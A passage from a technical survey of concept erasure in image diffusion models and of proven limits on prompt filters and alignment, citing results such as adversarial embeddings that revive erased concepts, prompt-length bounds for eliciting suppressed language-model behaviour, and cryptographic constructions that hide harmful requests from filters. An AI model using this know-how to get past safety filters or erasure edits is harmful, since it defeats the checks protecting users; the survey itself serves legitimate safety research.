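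Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the problem with an extra penalty λ on changes to W. With one concept to erase and no list of concepts to keep, the solution is simple enough to show how the edit treats any other embedding e:

W′e = We + [(c · e) / (λ + ‖c‖²)] · W(a − c)

The factor in square brackets measures how much e overlaps with c. If e is the concept's name, the factor is close to one and the anchor replaces the concept. If e has the same length as c and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it, the factor is at most one fifth, so most of the old response remains. If e is at right angles to c, nothing changes. UCE is therefore, by construction, a graded filter around the name. A list of concepts to keep complicates the measure of overlap, but the edit still depends on that overlap.

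In the full solution, UCE multiplies every key and value matrix by the same matrix M, which it calculates from the embeddings alone. Unless M happens to have no inverse, every set of keys and values that the original network could receive is still available from some embedding. The edit therefore changes which embedding leads to the concept but leaves the concept in the rest of the network. The algebra does not prove that a real prompt produces such an embedding. But Gong and colleagues found that a UCE model that drew landscapes and other unrelated images for "nudity" produced nude images again when given an embedding that they had calculated.

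Fine-tuning methods can also use anchors, by training the network to predict under the concept's name what it used to predict under the anchor. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied which anchors work best, using 25 object classes in five groups and 500 images per class. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but erased poorly, since "waste collection vehicle" leads to much the same picture as "garbage truck". Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchors were close relatives of the concept, such as a moving van for a garbage truck or a Clumber spaniel for an English springer. Bui and colleagues propose a method that searches for such an anchor automatically.

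An anchor gives the old prompt a new meaning. The training objective does not address whether the model can still draw a garbage truck from some other input.

### Guidance during generation

The same arithmetic can also steer an unedited model while it draws. The simplest version is a negative prompt, which puts a description n of the unwanted content in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula. Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, instead keeps the usual formula and subtracts a further term. In the notation used here, and following the summary by Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it uses

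ε(xₜ, ∅) + γ · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)] − μ · [ε(xₜ, n) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

where c is now the user's prompt and μ varies with how close that prompt comes to the unwanted content. SAFREE, a later method, adjusts the words of the prompt before they reach the network, moving their embeddings away from a region spanned by unsafe terms.

ESD essentially writes this kind of steering into the weights, and it worked better in the one direct comparison with human judges. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Images from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and real works by similar artists averaged 3.16. The average fell to 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with SLD and 1.12 with ESD-x. The study was small, but the gap between ESD-x and the other two methods is large.

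This kind of guidance works only if the model still associates the words in n with the unwanted content, because otherwise the last bracket does not point towards that content.

### The input-filter argument

Pham and colleagues argue that methods such as ESD mostly filter the input, because the loss constrains the network's predictions only under the prompts used in training. They also observe that unedited models learn a many-to-many mapping between prompts and images, so many embeddings far from a concept's name also produce the concept. Those embeddings may keep working after the edit if the loss does not involve them.

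The conclusion is limited to "may" because all prompts share the same weights. The Eiffel Tower experiment showed that changing the response to one prompt changes the response to others, and the argument doesn't rule out the change spreading to every route. Experiments are needed to measure how far it spreads.

Pham and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style. They searched for embeddings that would produce the style within given ranges of cosine similarity to the embedding of "Van Gogh". In the unedited model, embeddings at many different distances produced the style, and only the most distant ones began to fail. In the ESD version, embeddings close to the name no longer worked, but more distant ones still did. They had conjectured before the study that ESD suppresses a concept only when the prompt states its name. ESD blocked somewhat more than that, a neighbourhood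 around the name, but they considered this only a small part of the space of inputs that lead to the style.

The study covers one artist and one edit, and its evidence is a row of pictures for each model, with no success rates. An optimiser found the embeddings, so they may not match any words. Pham and colleagues' small digit model provides better evidence for the argument. They fine-tuned it to draw one of the other nine digits when asked for a zero. Even a grid with only five values for each number in the embedding contained embeddings that produced a zero with very high probability. However, results from a model that draws digits may not hold for a general image model.

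A similar pattern appears with real words. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how much the noise predictions changed for that word and related ones. They changed substantially for "nudity" and "naked", but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The measurement used only the noisiest step of the process, so it cannot show what the finished images would look like. However, about 20 per cent of the test prompts still produced nudity in the ESD model, without any search for more effective prompts.

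The experiments on anchors suggest why this happens. Bui and colleagues found that erasing a concept strongly affected only closely related concepts, almost regardless of the anchor. Erasing "English springer" made the model worse at drawing other dogs but left most vehicles and buildings alone. The exceptions were a few classes, such as oboes, that the model already drew poorly. Owners want this locality because it limits damage to other concepts, but an edit with only local effects will probably also leave distant routes to the target concept intact.

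### Training on more prompts

The natural reply is to train on more prompts than the name. One way to find them is adversarial training, an idea from image classification in which each training step first looks for an input that defeats the current model and then trains on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it to erasure in a method called AdvUnlearn. Its objective has two levels:

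minimise ℓ(θ, c\*) over the weights θ, where c\* is the prompt near c that best revives the concept in the model with weights θ

Here ℓ is the ESD loss with c\* in place of the name. The levels depend on each other, because every change to θ can change which prompt is most dangerous. The procedure therefore alternates between them, running 30 search steps for each of 1,000 weight updates.

Used alone, this objective damaged the model. In a recovery test for nudity it lowered the rate from 73 to 43 per cent, but the FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues then added a second term to the loss:

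λ · average of ‖ε′(xₜ, r) − ε(xₜ, r)‖²

This penalises changes to the predictions under 243 harmless prompts r, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. In the U-Net, it restored most of the image quality but lost most of the gain in robustness. Zhang and colleagues then moved the edit to the text encoder, where the recovery rate fell to 21 per cent with an FID of 19.3. At 79 seconds per update, the full procedure takes about 22 hours on one GPU. A faster version with a single search step takes about three and a half hours but is somewhat less robust.

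Moving the edit to the text encoder is effective against prompts, but it also makes the edit more literally a filter. Zhang and colleagues showed that the edited encoder can replace the one in other models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and suppress nudity there with no further training. This is convenient for model owners, but the U-Net, the network that draws the image, is unchanged and can still draw the concept. *TEA* (2026), which also changes only the text encoder, reports an average recovery rate of 7.5 per cent on three tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

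Gong and colleagues apply the same idea to closed-form edits. Their method, RECE, starts with a UCE edit, calculates an embedding that still leads to the concept in the edited model, erases that embedding, and repeats the cycle. Erasing these embeddings directly made the model much worse at unrelated images, so the calculation includes a penalty that keeps them short. This helps because, in the UCE formula, the change to other embeddings approaches zero as c does. The process takes three seconds. On the 4,703 benchmark prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. However, each round only multiplies the matrices by another factor. By the same algebra as before, some embedding should still lead to the concept after any number of rounds, though it may lie far from anything that real text produces.

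With all such alternating methods, the model has to resist a growing set of prompts while keeping its other abilities, and each round of edits damages it further. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, address this by separating the search from the final edit. They first alternate between erasing the concept and looking for embeddings that revive it, then keep the embeddings and discard the damaged model. In the second stage, they return to the original model and erase the concept once, using a target that combines several noise predictions, with positive weight on an anchor and negative weight on the embeddings from the first stage.

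Srivatsan and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including AdvUnlearn and RECE, leave "blind spots" because they do not search the embedding space thoroughly enough. Zhang and colleagues' own results for AdvUnlearn support this. The test recovered nudity in 21 per cent of cases when limited to real tokens and 39 per cent when it could use any embedding. For "parachute", the figures were 14 and 48 per cent. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that STEREO withstands the test with free embeddings and AdvUnlearn does not, but finds that STEREO's robustness comes with lower image quality.

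All of these methods look for unusual inputs. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, add ordinary ones. They describe a keyword as a "narrow point estimate" of a concept that people can mention in countless ways, and train on the name in many contexts. Each prompt has an anchor with the same context, so that the model learns to treat "Barack Obama waving" like "a man waving". The loss has the same form as before, averaged over contexts s:

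average of ‖ε′(xₜ, s + c) − ε(xₜ, s + a)‖²

Matching the contexts leaves the concept as the only difference between the two prompts, so the edit is less likely to disturb waving. This was not enough for closed-form edits of cross-attention, where training on whole prompts still damaged the shared context. For these edits, Pham, Truong and colleagues blend the embedding of the name with embeddings from other contexts and leave the remaining words alone. They call the approach Diversified Unlearning and add it to existing methods. It improved erasure, preserved other concepts better, and made the models more resistant to three recovery tests.

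This is encouraging, because adversarial training usually improves robustness but weakens other abilities. But every training prompt of the form s + c still contains the concept's name. Only the context varies, so the set doesn't include a description such as "the first Black U.S. president" unless someone adds it.

### What a longer list of prompts can guarantee

All these methods lengthen C, the list of prompts that conditional safety covers. This is useful because, if C includes the prompts that a good search finds, a low conditional risk means that an adversary with a similar search and budget will probably fail. That may be most of what the owner of a hosted service needs if users can only type text.

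The guarantee still covers only the prompts on the list, and no search can confirm that a longer list has raised L. Even for prompts on the list, a low training loss does not ensure a low risk, so a tester still has to generate images and count those that show the concept.

Each trained embedding may also protect its surroundings, but if each protects only a small region, covering every possible word vector is as impractical as searching a grid of them. The embeddings that lead to a particular concept probably vary in far fewer directions, which would make them much easier to cover. *SuMa* relies on this. It identifies a subspace that captures the concept and maps all of it onto the subspace of a closely related concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. This is a clear improvement on a list because a subspace contains infinitely many embeddings, but the guarantee still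 depends on having found the right subspace.

These methods all deal with text, and none of them trains the network's response to the empty prompt away from the concept. In the tests for Taylor Swift, the STEREO model withstood every prompt-based test but failed the test that used no text.

### Adding guidance to an edited model

An owner might try to make up for the gaps in an edit by adding guidance during generation. Shin and colleagues tested this in 2025 with DUO, an edit that trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images. They made four versions, from the strongest edit (β = 250) to the weakest (β = 2,000), and added either SLD or SAFREE. The figures are the percentage of images in which a detector found no unsafe content:

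| β | Nudity: edit alone | with SLD | with SAFREE | Violence: edit alone | with SLD | with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 |

Prompt-based guidance roughly tripled the share of safe images in the violence test at β = 2,000, so Shin and colleagues' claim that it is ineffective for edited models is too strong for the weaker edits. With the stronger edits, guidance added little and in several cases made things worse.

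Shin and colleagues' explanation is that the edited model no longer responds to the words in the negative prompt. In the SLD formula, ε(xₜ, n) is then nearly the same as ε(xₜ, ∅), so the last bracket is close to zero. An ESD model could do even worse. If its training had reached the target exactly, the bracket would have the opposite sign, and subtracting it would push the image towards the concept. Shin and colleagues did not test ESD, but an owner who plans to combine it with SLD should check for this.

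Shin and colleagues then replaced the words of the negative prompt with an embedding learned from unsafe images, and the guidance worked again. For nudity at β = 1,000, the share of safe images with SLD rose from 71.6 to 98.9 per cent, although the images also resembled the original model's output less. This supports the input-filter argument, because the edited model had stopped responding to the words for the concept but still responded to an embedding of it. When they gave the same embedding to the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a prompt, it also produced a harmful image, which suggests that this route to the concept existed before the edit and that the edit did not remove it.

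## What has been proved about filters and partial suppression

In practice, longer prompt lists, better anchors and added guidance all left some routes to a concept open. For language models, researchers have also proved that under certain conditions some route must stay open, however well the owner suppresses a behaviour or filters the prompts. Not all of those conditions hold for an image model or for a given deployed filter.

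### Suppressed behaviour and the length of a prompt

Pham and colleagues' unconditional criterion limits the complexity of the input because a long enough prompt may draw out anything. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem of this kind. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

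P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved source, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem needs α to be above zero, however small. P₋ must stay ill-behaved after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two sources must also be distinguishable. If someone draws text from P₋, each further sentence must on average be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale. Then, for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

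(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The idea behind the proof is Bayes' rule. A language model continues a text, so every sentence of the prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from:

odds of P₋ after prompt s = [α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds by roughly e^β, whereas making the behaviour rarer lowers the starting odds only once. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 4.0 sentences if α is one in a million and 6.7 if α is one in a trillion, so the user needs fewer than three extra sentences when the behaviour is a million times rarer.

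Wolf and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, other common safeguards also lengthen the prompt a user needs but don't rule it out. A fixed safety instruction placed before the user's text lengthens the prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds (log n)/β sentences, which is 1.4 for 1,000 answers and β = 5.

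Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly as a substitute. For one chat model, they estimated log(1/α)/β at about three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed when prompts reached about that length. The behaviours were mild traits such as disagreeableness, so the estimate may not apply to dangerous knowledge. The estimated β was also about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the one without safety training. They conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, and that the second effect shortens the prompt needed to elicit it.

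The condition that P₋ stays ill-behaved matters because a language model gives practically every string some positive probability. If that were enough, the theorem would show that erasure is always impossible. The theorem applies to a model that still has an organised way of producing the behaviour, even if it rarely uses it. It doesn't apply to a model that produces a forbidden sentence purely by chance, say one time in a million and independently each time. The probability that the text stays forbidden then falls with every sentence, so no ill-behaved source keeps a fixed weight α.

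The theorem does not directly cover image models such as Stable Diffusion, which take the prompt as a separate input and don't continue it. But Bayes' rule works the same way in a coherent model of captions and images. Suppose a style has a probability of one in a million without a prompt, and a user writes ten phrases that are each four times as common in captions of pictures in that style as in other captions. If the phrases are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which makes the style about as likely as not. An edited network may not be coherent, so this analogy doesn't prove anything about a particular edit.

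### Filters with less computing power than the model

An owner could leave the behaviour in the model and screen the prompts instead. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an efficient prompt filter does not always exist. They assume an untrusted model and a source that produces very many different innocent prompts. The filter's designer can query the model during training but cannot see its weights, and the filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through. For any such source, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Generating the harmful prompts takes about as long as generating the innocent ones.

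The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can shorten. If a prompt contains a request locked this way, a model with enough time can open it and comply. A filter that has to decide sooner cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The argument fails unless the model has more computing power than the filter, because a filter that could run as long as the model could also open the puzzle. Ball and colleagues give two reasons to expect this difference. An owner could use an equally powerful filter in place of the model, and someone would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. The first reason seems too strong, since a filter only has to recognise bad requests and may be poor at answering good ones. A better reason is probably that few services would spend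 as much money on checking a prompt as on answering it.

A secret can take the place of extra computing time. Ball and colleagues prove versions of the result in which the filter may run for any polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length:

| What the filter checks | How long it may run | Why it fails | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less time than the model | The model has time to open the puzzle | Time-lock puzzles exist |
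| Prompts | Any polynomial time | The model and the user share a secret key | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | The user has the model's public key, and only the model has the matching secret key | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | Any polynomial time, even longer than the model | Recognising the harm takes too long | Time-lock puzzles exist |

In the two versions with keys, someone must have built the model to cooperate with malicious users. Ball and colleagues accept that such settings may be uncommon today.

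### Output filters and rewritten prompts

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it receives both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Their theorem therefore concerns harm that depends on an answer's consequences, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They represent these consequences by an oracle, a source of correct verdicts that neither the model nor the filter can consult while in use. They show that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and an oracle that classifies the second model's outputs as harmful, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the two models' outputs.

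This matters little for Van Gogh's style or a singer's face, which a classifier or a human judge can recognise in the image. It matters more for language models, whose answers may be harmful in ways that only an expert would notice.

A filter might also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues connect this case to watermarking, which hides a detectable mark in generated text. If a watermark can survive a given class of edits, then for some model a harmful prompt can survive a filter that makes only those edits. They add that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved, so it isn't clear how much rewriting this result covers.

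### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

All the assumptions in the table are unproved. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that nobody has shown that any function in use is one-way. AI systems produced several results in cryptography during 2026, so the assumptions need checking again.

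Ball and colleagues use the original time-lock puzzle, which requires squaring a number many times and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Its security depends on the sequential squaring assumption, which *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) states as a conjecture. Anyone who can factor n has a shortcut, but under this assumption, someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, however many processors they have.

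Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a paper with a proof, generated by a Google system called Cogentic, that improves on the 1992 guarantee for factoring time. The new bound still grows faster than any polynomial, and it mostly confirms the speed that researchers already expected of the best practical methods. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that rumours of a break of 2048-bit RSA, a widely used encryption method that depends on factoring, did not prove true. But an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help break an 896-bit challenge in September. None of these results speeds up the squaring for someone who cannot factor n, and *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (September 2026) still lists sequential squaring among the foundations for such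 puzzles.

A large quantum computer would break the original puzzle, so researchers have also built puzzles from lattice problems, which they hope will resist quantum attack. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens some of these problems in theory. According to statements quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the algorithm affects "structured" lattices, and the company's other findings raised confidence in unstructured ones. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The algorithm's effect on lattice-based puzzles depends on which version of the problem they use.

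There is also less reason to trust public-key encryption based on elliptic curves. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an algorithm by researchers in Bochum that solves the underlying problem in less than exponential but more than polynomial time. Ball and colleagues' theorem would hold even if elliptic-curve encryption were broken, because it needs only one secure scheme of any kind. Their theorems also don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain computing problems are. Root.cz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of it in October.

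The assumptions therefore still stood in early December 2026 as far as the public record shows, but that record is incomplete. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency called new discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat", while the agency and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If an assumption failed, that would remove one proof that some prompt filters must fail, but it would not make prompt filters reliable.

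### Is there a floor under the remaining harm?

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) combines partial suppression with a filter. It calls a change to a model support-preserving if every output that was possible before is still possible afterwards. Its first theorem, which follows almost immediately, is that if training multiplies the probability of each harmful output by a positive factor, the total probability of harmful outputs stays positive. The objective from which Gandikota and colleagues derived ESD has this property.

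Dutt and colleagues then add a filter that may query the model at most q times per prompt. They propose that, for each q, the share of harmful outputs cannot fall below some positive floor. This is true only if the filter must return one of the model's answers. A filter that may refuse can reduce the share to zero by refusing everything, although that would make the service useless.

Even when the filter must return an answer, the floor can be negligible. Suppose each answer is harmful with probability 0.42, independently of the others, and the filter recognises harm perfectly. Given 16 answers, it returns a harmful one only if all 16 are harmful, which happens less than once in a million prompts.

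Two further theorems deal with filters that are less able to recognise harm. One assumes that one-way functions exist and, like Ball and colleagues' result on outputs, makes harm depend on a feature that no efficient filter can detect. The other concerns filters that receive only statistical summaries of the model's behaviour. After m queries, the remaining harm is at least of the order of d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful events can be. This bound approaches zero as m grows, so it limits how quickly queries can reduce harm but does not imply that some harm must always remain. Dutt and colleagues give only proof sketches for these results.

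They also ran experiments on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful outputs for the filter that usually did best, which sampled several answers and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
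| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rate levels off above zero, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Between 16 and 64 queries, the rate fell by two or three percentage points in all nine combinations of model and filter that they list. With one query, a filter that must return its only sample cannot affect the rate, yet the rates for the three filters differ by up to three points. Differences of that size may therefore be noise, and the numbers fit a slow decline about as well as a plateau.

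These results also fit more than one explanation. The filter may have missed harmful answers, or some prompts may have produced them nearly every time, leaving no safe answer to pick. The researchers also used keyword rules to decide which outputs counted as harmful, and caution that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

### From the theorems to a deployed model

Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which fast prompt filters fail. They do not prove that the filter on a given service fails, and they concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. That model has to find and open a locked request, and there is no evidence that Stable Diffusion, for instance, can do this. The theorem rules out a method for making fast filters that works on every model without access to the model's internals. Their broader conclusion, that "safety cannot be achieved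 by designing filters external to the LLM internals", goes further than the theorem.

They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason for caution, especially when the owner doesn't trust the model's developer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary filters fail. The theorem also doesn't cover weight edits that behave like filters, because they are part of the network and have its full computing power.

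In response to their theorem, Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts may help in theory. However, an owner cannot use their formula to choose a safe limit, because it gives a length that is sufficient to bring out the behaviour, and a shorter prompt might also work. The three sentences that they estimated for Llama 2 would also fit within almost any practical limit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads at most 77 tokens, but a user who can supply a prompt embedding directly can set hundreds of precise numbers for each token. A long prompt may also supply much of the content itself.

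Access to the weights matters more than prompt length. Wolf and colleagues assume that users can influence a trained model only through its prompts, which is roughly true of a hosted service. But someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model further, or run it without the outside filter, as users of the first Stable Diffusion could. They don't need to disguise a prompt, so the theorems about outside filters are largely irrelevant to released models.

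### What a filter can still offer

On a hosted service, an output filter can catch images that prompt-based edits miss, because it examines the image whatever the prompt was. The rare string in the earlier worked example produced the concept in 90 per cent of images. If a classifier catches 95 per cent of those images, the chance that the string delivers the concept to a user falls to 4.5 per cent per image, even if nobody knows about the string. The owner can also replace the classifier without retraining the model.

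A risk of 4.5 per cent per attempt is still high if a user keeps trying. If the classifier's misses are independent, 50 attempts give a 90 per cent chance that at least one image gets through. The service therefore also has to limit repeated attempts, which it can do only while it controls the accounts and the computers that run the model.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem depends on a difference in computing power, which an owner can also reduce by having a slower, more capable model examine some requests. Examining only the prompts that the fast filter flags would not be enough, because the theorem concerns prompts that the fast filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. The slower model would also have to check a random share of the unflagged requests, and any disguised prompt outside that share would still get through.

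## Subtracting a concept from the weights: task vectors

Filters outside a model protect it only while its owner runs it, and the weight edits described so far depend on a list of prompts. Pham and colleagues proposed an edit that doesn't need one. It is apparently the first edit that researchers explicitly presented as unconditional erasure.

### The edit

The edit builds on Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who called the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning a task vector:

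τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Here θ stands for all of the model's weights, so τ has one entry for each weight. Adding τ to the original model gives the fine-tuned one. Subtracting a multiple α of it gives the edited model:

θ(edited) = θ(original) − α · τ

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on CLIP, used as an image classifier. They wanted it to forget eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, and used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to check for collateral damage. These are the accuracies for the largest model they tested:

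| | Tasks to forget | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector did little, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to do worse on the tasks, ruined the model for everything else. This is probably because its steps tend to grow as the model gets worse, whereas a task vector comes from training whose steps shrink as the model improves.

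Pham and colleagues applied the method to the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned the U-Net for 1,000 steps on 30 pictures of the concept, each with an empty caption. Half of the pictures came from Google Images, and the model generated the other half.

### Why subtraction raises the error

Let ℓ(θ) be the model's average squared error when it predicts the noise in images of the concept under the empty prompt. Fine-tuning reduces this error by moving the weights against its gradient. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, point out that after one step of plain gradient descent on the whole training set, the task vector is exactly

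τ = −s · ∇ℓ(θ)

where s is the step size. Subtracting α · τ therefore moves the weights up the gradient. For a small move, the error changes by the gradient times the move:

ℓ(θ − ατ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + αs · ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so the model gets worse at denoising images of the concept. The calculation involves no prompt.

Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and its later gradients differ from the first. On image-classification benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients from the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the gradient from the first pass. But 1,000 steps on 30 pictures amount to at least 33 passes, so the formula can only roughly describe the edit to Stable Diffusion.

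The formula also covers only the empty prompt. For images of the concept under some other prompt c, with error ℓ_c, the same expansion gives

ℓ_c(θ − ατ) ≈ ℓ_c(θ) + αs · [∇ℓ_c(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ)]

The error under c rises only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The weight changes that help the model draw a Van Gogh without text must also help it draw one under c. This alignment is plausible because every prompt uses the same image layers. It is the main reason to expect the edit to reach prompts that nobody listed, but the method does not enforce it.

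The same overlap can harm other concepts. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured how fine-tuning on a task changes the match between images and texts in CLIP-like models. Within one model, the changes for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.227. The similarity was 0.573 between two satellite-image tasks and −0.149 between recognising cars and recognising scenes. Subtracting what a model learned about one concept will probably do most harm to closely related concepts.

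### Why large strengths cause damage

The first-order formula ignores curvature, meaning how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. The next term in the expansion is

(α² / 2) · τᵀHτ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error. This term grows with the square of α. It matters most for unrelated images, because the original training should have brought the average error on them close to a minimum, where the gradient is nearly zero. The first-order change is then small, and curvature accounts for most of the damage.

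Suppose an invented model has a single weight w, which starts at 0. Its error is (w − 1)² on the concept and w² on everything else. Fine-tuning moves w to 0.5, so τ is 0.5.

| α | New w | Rise in error on the concept | First-order estimate of that rise | Rise in error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Raising α from 1 to 4 multiplies the effect on the concept by 6.4 and the damage elsewhere by 16.

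Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested how much of task arithmetic the first-order approximation explains. They replaced CLIP with its linear approximation and applied the same task vectors. When they added the vectors for eight tasks, average accuracy in one model was 57.1 per cent with the approximation and 71.4 per cent with the real network, so the first-order account is incomplete. When they subtracted vectors to make the model forget tasks, the approximation worked better, cutting accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 14.8 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for the real network, at about the same ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that curvature interferes with subtraction.

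Their explanation is "weight disentanglement", meaning that different directions in weight space affect different kinds of input. In CLIP this largely held near the original weights, but tasks interfered with each other more when the multiples exceeded 1, and the best α was usually below 1. Pham and colleagues needed values as high as 4 for Stable Diffusion. *HyperErase* (2026), which trains a network to generate erasing edits, describes a similar failure. When the generated weights are too large, they keep the right direction but push the U-Net away from what it learned about denoising, which corrupts the images. Corrupted images also lack Van Gogh's style, so a low recovery rate is weak evidence of erasure unless the model still draws other things well.

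### The digit experiment

Pham and colleagues tested their unconditional criterion directly on a model small enough to search systematically. They trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave it a prompt of eight numbers instead of text. The concept to erase was the digit 0.

They compared the original model with two edited versions. The prompt-tied version is the fine-tuned model mentioned earlier, which draws another digit when asked for 0. For the task-vector version, they fine-tuned a copy to draw only zeros, with no prompt at all, and subtracted the change. A classifier then checked whether each model drew the digit that the prompt asked for:

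| | Digit 0 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Prompt-tied edit | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Task-vector edit | 0.4% | 97.3% |

The two edits do almost equally well on this ordinary test. Pham and colleagues then searched the prompt space with grids of L values for each number, from L = 1 to L = 5. The largest grid had 390,625 prompts, and they considered the 1,679,616 prompts at L = 6 too many to compute. For each grid, they recorded the highest probability of a zero that any prompt gave.

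The original and prompt-tied models both had substantial worst-case probabilities even on fairly coarse grids, and the prompt-tied model's was very high at L = 5. The task-vector model's worst case was lower throughout, and it was the only model for which the search gave a useful limit on the risk at L = 5. A separate search that could set the eight numbers to any values recovered the zero from the original and prompt-tied models but not from the task-vector model.

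This is good evidence that an edit can affect much more than the prompt for the concept. The search covered every point on the grid, so it is much stronger evidence than a few failed attacks. But Pham and colleagues state the result for L of 5 and above, and the grids stop at 5. Their example of a more complex prompt contains values such as 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2. If the values run from −1 to 1, a grid that includes this prompt needs 11 values for each number, which makes about 214 million prompts.

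The digit model was also an easy case. It had only ten concepts, and removing one lowered accuracy on the others by less than a percentage point. A general image model has many concepts that share shapes, textures and settings.

### Choosing the strength for a large model

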